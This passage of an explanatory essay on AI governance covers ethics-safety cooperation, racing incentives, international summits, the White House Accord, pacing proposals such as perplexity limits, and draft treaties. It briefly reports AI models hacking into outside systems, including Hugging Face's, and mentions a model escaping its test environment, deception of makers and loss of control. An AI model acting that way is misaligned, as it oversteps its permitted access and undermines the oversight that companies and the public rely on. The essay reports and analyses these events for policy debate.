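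The recommendation also depends on having plenty of time. In July 2025 the Brookings commentary said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By November 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and AI development there had sped up. Writing code is only part of research, but it is no longer reasonable to assume there is plenty of time. The commentary says protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence, so someone who accepted its argument in 2025 should now want to spend more on extreme risks.

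It is also unclear what "most" refers to. The biggest charitable funders already spend far more on extreme risks than on present harms. Following the advice might therefore mean asking governments to pay for work on present harms, without asking the funders to change anything.

### Which measures serve both aims?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for cooperation between AI ethics and AI safety in 3,555 papers, split almost equally between the two fields. An AI model scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined ideas from both. Only 59 papers scored high on both measures, while 95.4% scored low on both. Another 32 engaged closely with the other field without combining ideas, usually to reject its views. Most of the low scores may reflect the papers' topics rather than hostility or narrow-mindedness,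 since a paper about blurred images, for example, has little reason to discuss Gebru or Hinton.

The existing links between the two fields are fragile. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of the papers they studied accounted for more than 85% of the connections. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) welcomed a conference meant to unite the fields. But one said that safety groups "have money and presence", and another said that the attempt "didn't quite work this year".

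Joint work makes more sense for some measures than for others.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Can find bias and errors before release | Can find deception and dangerous abilities before release |
| Incident reporting | Reveals repeated frauds or misdiagnoses | Reveals early failures of control |
| Protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers | Keeps services running | Limits the damage that a hostile AI or a terrorist could do |
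| Audits of hiring software | Find discrimination | Almost none |
| A cap on AI capabilities | Little effect on products already in use | Delays or prevents the most dangerous systems |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Fewer tools for criminals, but more power for large companies | Fewer people able to remove a dangerous model's safeguards |

The first three give both camps something they want. The third is also the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend in "AI as Normal Technology", although they doubt that superintelligence is coming. Incident reporting may be the easiest to agree on, because it requires no predictions. A hospital reporting a run of missed tumours and a laboratory reporting a model escaping its test environment can use the same office and legal protections, even if different specialists read the reports.

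A cap on capabilities is harder for both camps to support. It might slow job losses and give schools time to adapt, but it wouldn't fix Teresa's software or stop someone from cloning her neighbour's voice. People who mainly care about present harms would be helping the other camp by supporting a cap, and could fairly ask for something in return, such as stricter rules for products already on sale.

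Limits on releasing weights cause a more direct conflict. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, even if people strip out the safeguards. But outside researchers can study an open model closely, and a hospital can run one without worrying that the supplier will withdraw it or raise the price. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a key disagreement here about how much centralised control over AI is justified. Most respondents to the UCL survey wanted advanced models to be open source, though O'Donovan and colleagues left them to decide what that meant. Companies could test each model first and publish the weights only of those that seem safe enough, but the two camps would have to agree on what "safe enough" means.

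### When time is short

A person who expects superintelligence within three years may think that joint agendas waste scarce time. Suppose the company in the testing example gives the joint team 25 days instead of 40. After 10 days of preparation, the team has 15 left, enough for the bias tests or the deception tests but not both. The alignment researcher would spend all 15 on the deception tests, because she thinks everyone's life may depend on the results. Teresa would object that the company will sell the model to hospitals next month. They agreed on a law without agreeing on priorities, but now they have to choose which tests to run.

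Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that joint work might sometimes dilute useful rules, and that the two fields may at times do better working separately or confronting each other. That matters if one field's concerns are much more urgent than the other's. But the two fields can share access to a model without sharing a budget. The law could guarantee 15 days for each set of tests, so that a company in a hurry couldn't make them compete for testing time.

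A short timetable can also be a reason to cooperate, since one testing bill with two groups of supporters may pass sooner than two separate bills. But the bill should stay narrow. If Teresa added audits of hiring software and the alignment researcher added a cap on capabilities, each addition would bring new opponents, and they might lose the outside testing they both wanted.

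## What has cooperation between companies and governments achieved?

The testing law that Teresa and the alignment researcher could both support would bind companies in only one country. To slow frontier AI everywhere, rival companies and governments would all have to hold back. Since 2023 governments have held four summits, sponsored a large scientific report and, along with the companies, signed a series of declarations. They have agreed repeatedly that the danger deserves attention, but no agreement has yet forced a company to build more slowly.

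### Why a promise to slow down is hard to keep

According to Martin, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that companies may face over self-improving AI. The invented scores here are simpler and leave out the chance of a disaster.

| | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
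| The company slows down | 6 | 1 |
| The company races | 8 | 4 |

In this dilemma, a company gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, but both companies would prefer slowing down together to racing each other. Such dilemmas are collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by letting others make the sacrifice.

Suppose a law takes 10 points from any company that inspectors catch racing. If they catch half the cheats, a company that races loses 5 points on average, and slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If they catch only one cheat in ten, racing while the rival slows down still earns 7 points on average, and the promise fails. The law needs both penalties and inspectors, however large the penalties are. It also has to set a limit clear enough for everyone to tell who has crossed it.

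Companies can sometimes enforce a promise themselves, because each can retaliate later if the other breaks it. If these scores are for a single year, a company that races alone gains 2 points in the first year. If its rival then races every year in return, the company gets 4 points a year instead of 6, and by the third year it is worse off overall than if it had kept the promise. The threat of retaliation doesn't work if a one-year lead is permanent, as a lead in self-improving AI might be.

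A government may also hesitate to punish companies for racing, because a slowdown in AI would affect the whole economy. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits on anyone, but Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models.

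The summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closest to setting a limit. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. But each company chose its own level and could change its mind later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a similar promise, to pause unilaterally if necessary, from its own safety policy.

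France hosted the next meeting in February 2025 under a new name, the AI Action Summit, and much of the agenda covered investment, jobs and access to AI. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain declined to. Vance had warned against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the statement contained too little on global governance and national security.

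India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, put more weight on spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. In his speech there, Sam Altman called for a global body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. That agency inspects nuclear plants, so a true equivalent would go far beyond anything the summits have produced. Altman also said that early forms of superintelligence could emerge within a couple of years, whereas the atomic agency took four years to establish, from President Eisenhower's proposal in 1953 to its creation in 1957.

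The broader agenda pleased people who worry about jobs and inequality and had complained that extinction dominated the discussion. But it did nothing to solve the collective action problem, because promises about jobs are as hard to enforce as those about superintelligence.

### What scientists could agree on

The governments at Bletchley also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report on advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a government that opposes every proposed rule can still accept its account of the evidence. Where experts disagree, it describes their different views instead of averaging them.

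This is useful for a subject like loss of control. The contributors report that experts differ widely on how likely it is, with some finding it implausible and others thinking it likely enough to prepare for. They agreed much more readily that the systems of early 2026 lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in some of them. The dispute is therefore mostly about future systems, which an average p(doom) would not show.

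The drawback is that such a report takes a long time to write. Five months after the 2026 edition came out, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. People contained the breach, so it wasn't a lasting loss of control, but it was the kind of evidence the contributors thought they had too little of in February.

A smaller group of Chinese and Western scientists has met since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, were among the early participants. In Beijing in March 2024, the group agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Others ruled out AI systems seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving their own makers. The group later met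 in Venice and Shanghai.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer endorsed almost the same red line on self-improvement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But neither he nor the scientists in Beijing specified how much oversight is enough, so a company whose staff approve thousands of lines of AI-written code that they have barely read could claim to be complying.

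The scientists in these dialogues can't commit their governments to anything, and the governments have agreed on very little. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei (2026) applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway software for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

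### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of security incidents and calls for a slower pace, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor is to check the controls again, and an independent committee of the company's board is to receive all the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

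The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. The accord sets no limit on what a company may build or how fast, so a company could pass every audit while racing its competitors. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

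On the same day, Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people doing some of the work the accord assigns to an internal team, but executives did not act on their warnings. The board committee is meant to prevent this, but it will work only if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

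Outside evaluation has a short and mixed record. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got extensive access to the company and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR had secured the right to disclose the fact of the redactions.

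Anthropic's reason is good, since publishing methods for speeding up research would make the race worse. But the public then has to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself found ambiguous. A regulator with the right to see all the evidence and the power to act on it would solve part of this problem without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

### Amodei's outline for a law

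In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. They would also have to obey a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training it considered too risky. This proposal comes much closer than the accord to solving the collective action problem, because it includes a limit, people to check compliance and a way to stop a company that ignores the limit.

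Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit on its own. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggests for everyone. The table of scores would lead us to expect this gap, since a company that waits alone lets its rivals catch up.

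Amodei thinks one company can achieve more by example than the table indicates. He calls this a "race to the top" and gives an example from recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could well spread practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to get companies to slow down because, as Amodei concedes, the strategy works best for the leading company, and being ahead also speeds up the field.

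Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The objection matters because Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he doesn't explain what evidence would persuade the company.

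### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

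Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest what should happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is true so far, though Altman and Brockman did suggest how to measure one. They favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

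Suppose a model reads one of Teresa's X-ray reports and tries to predict each word before seeing it. It gives the correct word a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, so the model did as well as someone guessing among four equally likely words. Its perplexity is 4. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 1.39, which they call the loss. Lower perplexity and lower loss both mean better prediction.

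Loss has predicted progress well, and it stays useful for longer than most tests. But it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, and it learns to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of how much this can add. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

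Kaplan raised this objection on behalf of Anthropic, along with two others. He said that a company could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because rewarding a system for results can teach it to break rules to get them. A badly designed limit might therefore lead companies to rely more on the part of training that people find hardest to control.

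Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. It could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity would look reassuringly high. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though weaker than other ways of pacing AI. One advantage over a limit on computing power is that perplexity reflects much of the improvement companies keep finding ways to get from the same chips.

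In this exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic shared information that such close competitors rarely give each other, and they did so within a few weeks, without a law requiring it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures even though they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan then published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures.

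### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France had not signed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron launched his own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call on 9 November, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and each company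 can decide for itself when testing is appropriate.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and their absence matters at least as much as the participation of those who did. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, the signatories write that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. For example, Canada and Norway, which both signed, can't regulate a model that Google trains in the United States, although they can restrict its sale at home.

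Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier development. It would also need the consent of those two governments, which have been the least willing to accept binding rules.

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a more ambitious request. According to Al Jazeera, he wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. That would be unusually fast. The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force, even though its members already shared a parliament and a court. But if companies are right that automated AI research is close, a framework that takes three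 years may come too late to affect it.

Few foreign policy specialists expect governments to keep up with AI. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that more than 80% of those surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to match the pace of development. The experts thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement, and more than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change.

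These respondents know about treaties but may not know much about AI. They split almost evenly on the technical question that would matter most to a treaty, with 46% expecting a few actors to control frontier AI in 2035 and 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups to be able to build it. A treaty would be far harder to enforce in the second case.

### Stricter plans

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's case, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a plan in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and several companies in several countries then scale up slowly. The companies would disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. Today such openness would help rivals go faster, which is why Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, but it would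 be much safer once all companies had to observe the same limits on how fast they scale up. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, expects that much of the audience won't listen, but still thinks it worthwhile "to recommend what would actually be good".

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further in November 2025 and drafted a treaty. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would monitor training above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations.

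To enforce this, the coalition would track AI chips and ban clusters of more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ threshold, but only about a week to reach the lower one.

Better methods would allow people to build more capable models within the same limit, so the draft also restricts research. Because a promising idea can fit in a notebook, inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever raised a similar worry in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023, arguing that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. If they are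 right, OpenAI can keep its newer promise never to build superintelligence unsafely but can't stop someone else from doing so.

The drafters admit that their treaty would give up useful AI and America's lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They reply that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that racing is more dangerous than any of these drawbacks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more may well agree, but someone who puts it at 0.4%, as the superforecasters did, has good reason to prefer a less drastic plan.

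| Agreement or plan | Shared limit on development | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None; each company sets its own | Mostly the company | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | None | Internal teams and an outside auditor | Bad publicity |
| Paris Call | None | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Bad publicity |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Rising limits, with no figure yet | Not specified | Not specified |
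| Amodei's outline | A wait of perhaps 60–90 days between much stronger models | Auditors and embedded evaluators | The government could block training |
| Draft treaty | No training above 10²⁴ operations | International inspectors | Sanctions, or disruption of the project |

Companies or governments have signed only the first three, and none of those has a shared limit.

### Does alarm help or hinder?

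The case that alarm helps rests mainly on timing. The Bletchley summit followed the pause letter and the extinction statement within months, and the United States and China both signed its declaration. In September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI backed Amodei's call for a slower pace within 24 hours, according to Martin. The White House, whose advisers had been mocking "doomers" a year earlier, brought the companies together just over two weeks later.

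In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argued that the wrong kind of alarm backfires. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they made a backlash inevitable by using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Vance's speech in Paris and the American refusal to sign fit that account. But the United States had just changed presidents, and the new administration, which was hostile to regulation, might have refused anyway. Amodei also has his own reasons for wanting people to see his warnings as the sober ones.

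Documented incidents seem to have influenced the content of agreements more than predictions of extinction. Most of the White House Accord is general, but its signatories specifically agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino traces this language to several disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The hotline with China and the alerts in the Paris Call are also for reporting incidents. An official who dismisses the risk of extinction can still see why a company should report that its model broke into someone else's computers.

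The foreign-policy experts may therefore be right that an accident is the most likely trigger for stricter rules. But waiting for one would be dangerous, since an accident bad enough to persuade everyone could kill many people, and the one Bengio and Hinton fear most would leave people unable to respond. Governments could learn more from smaller failures if companies had to report them. At present, companies choose most of what they disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed more than the law requires, while competing with companies that may not do the same.
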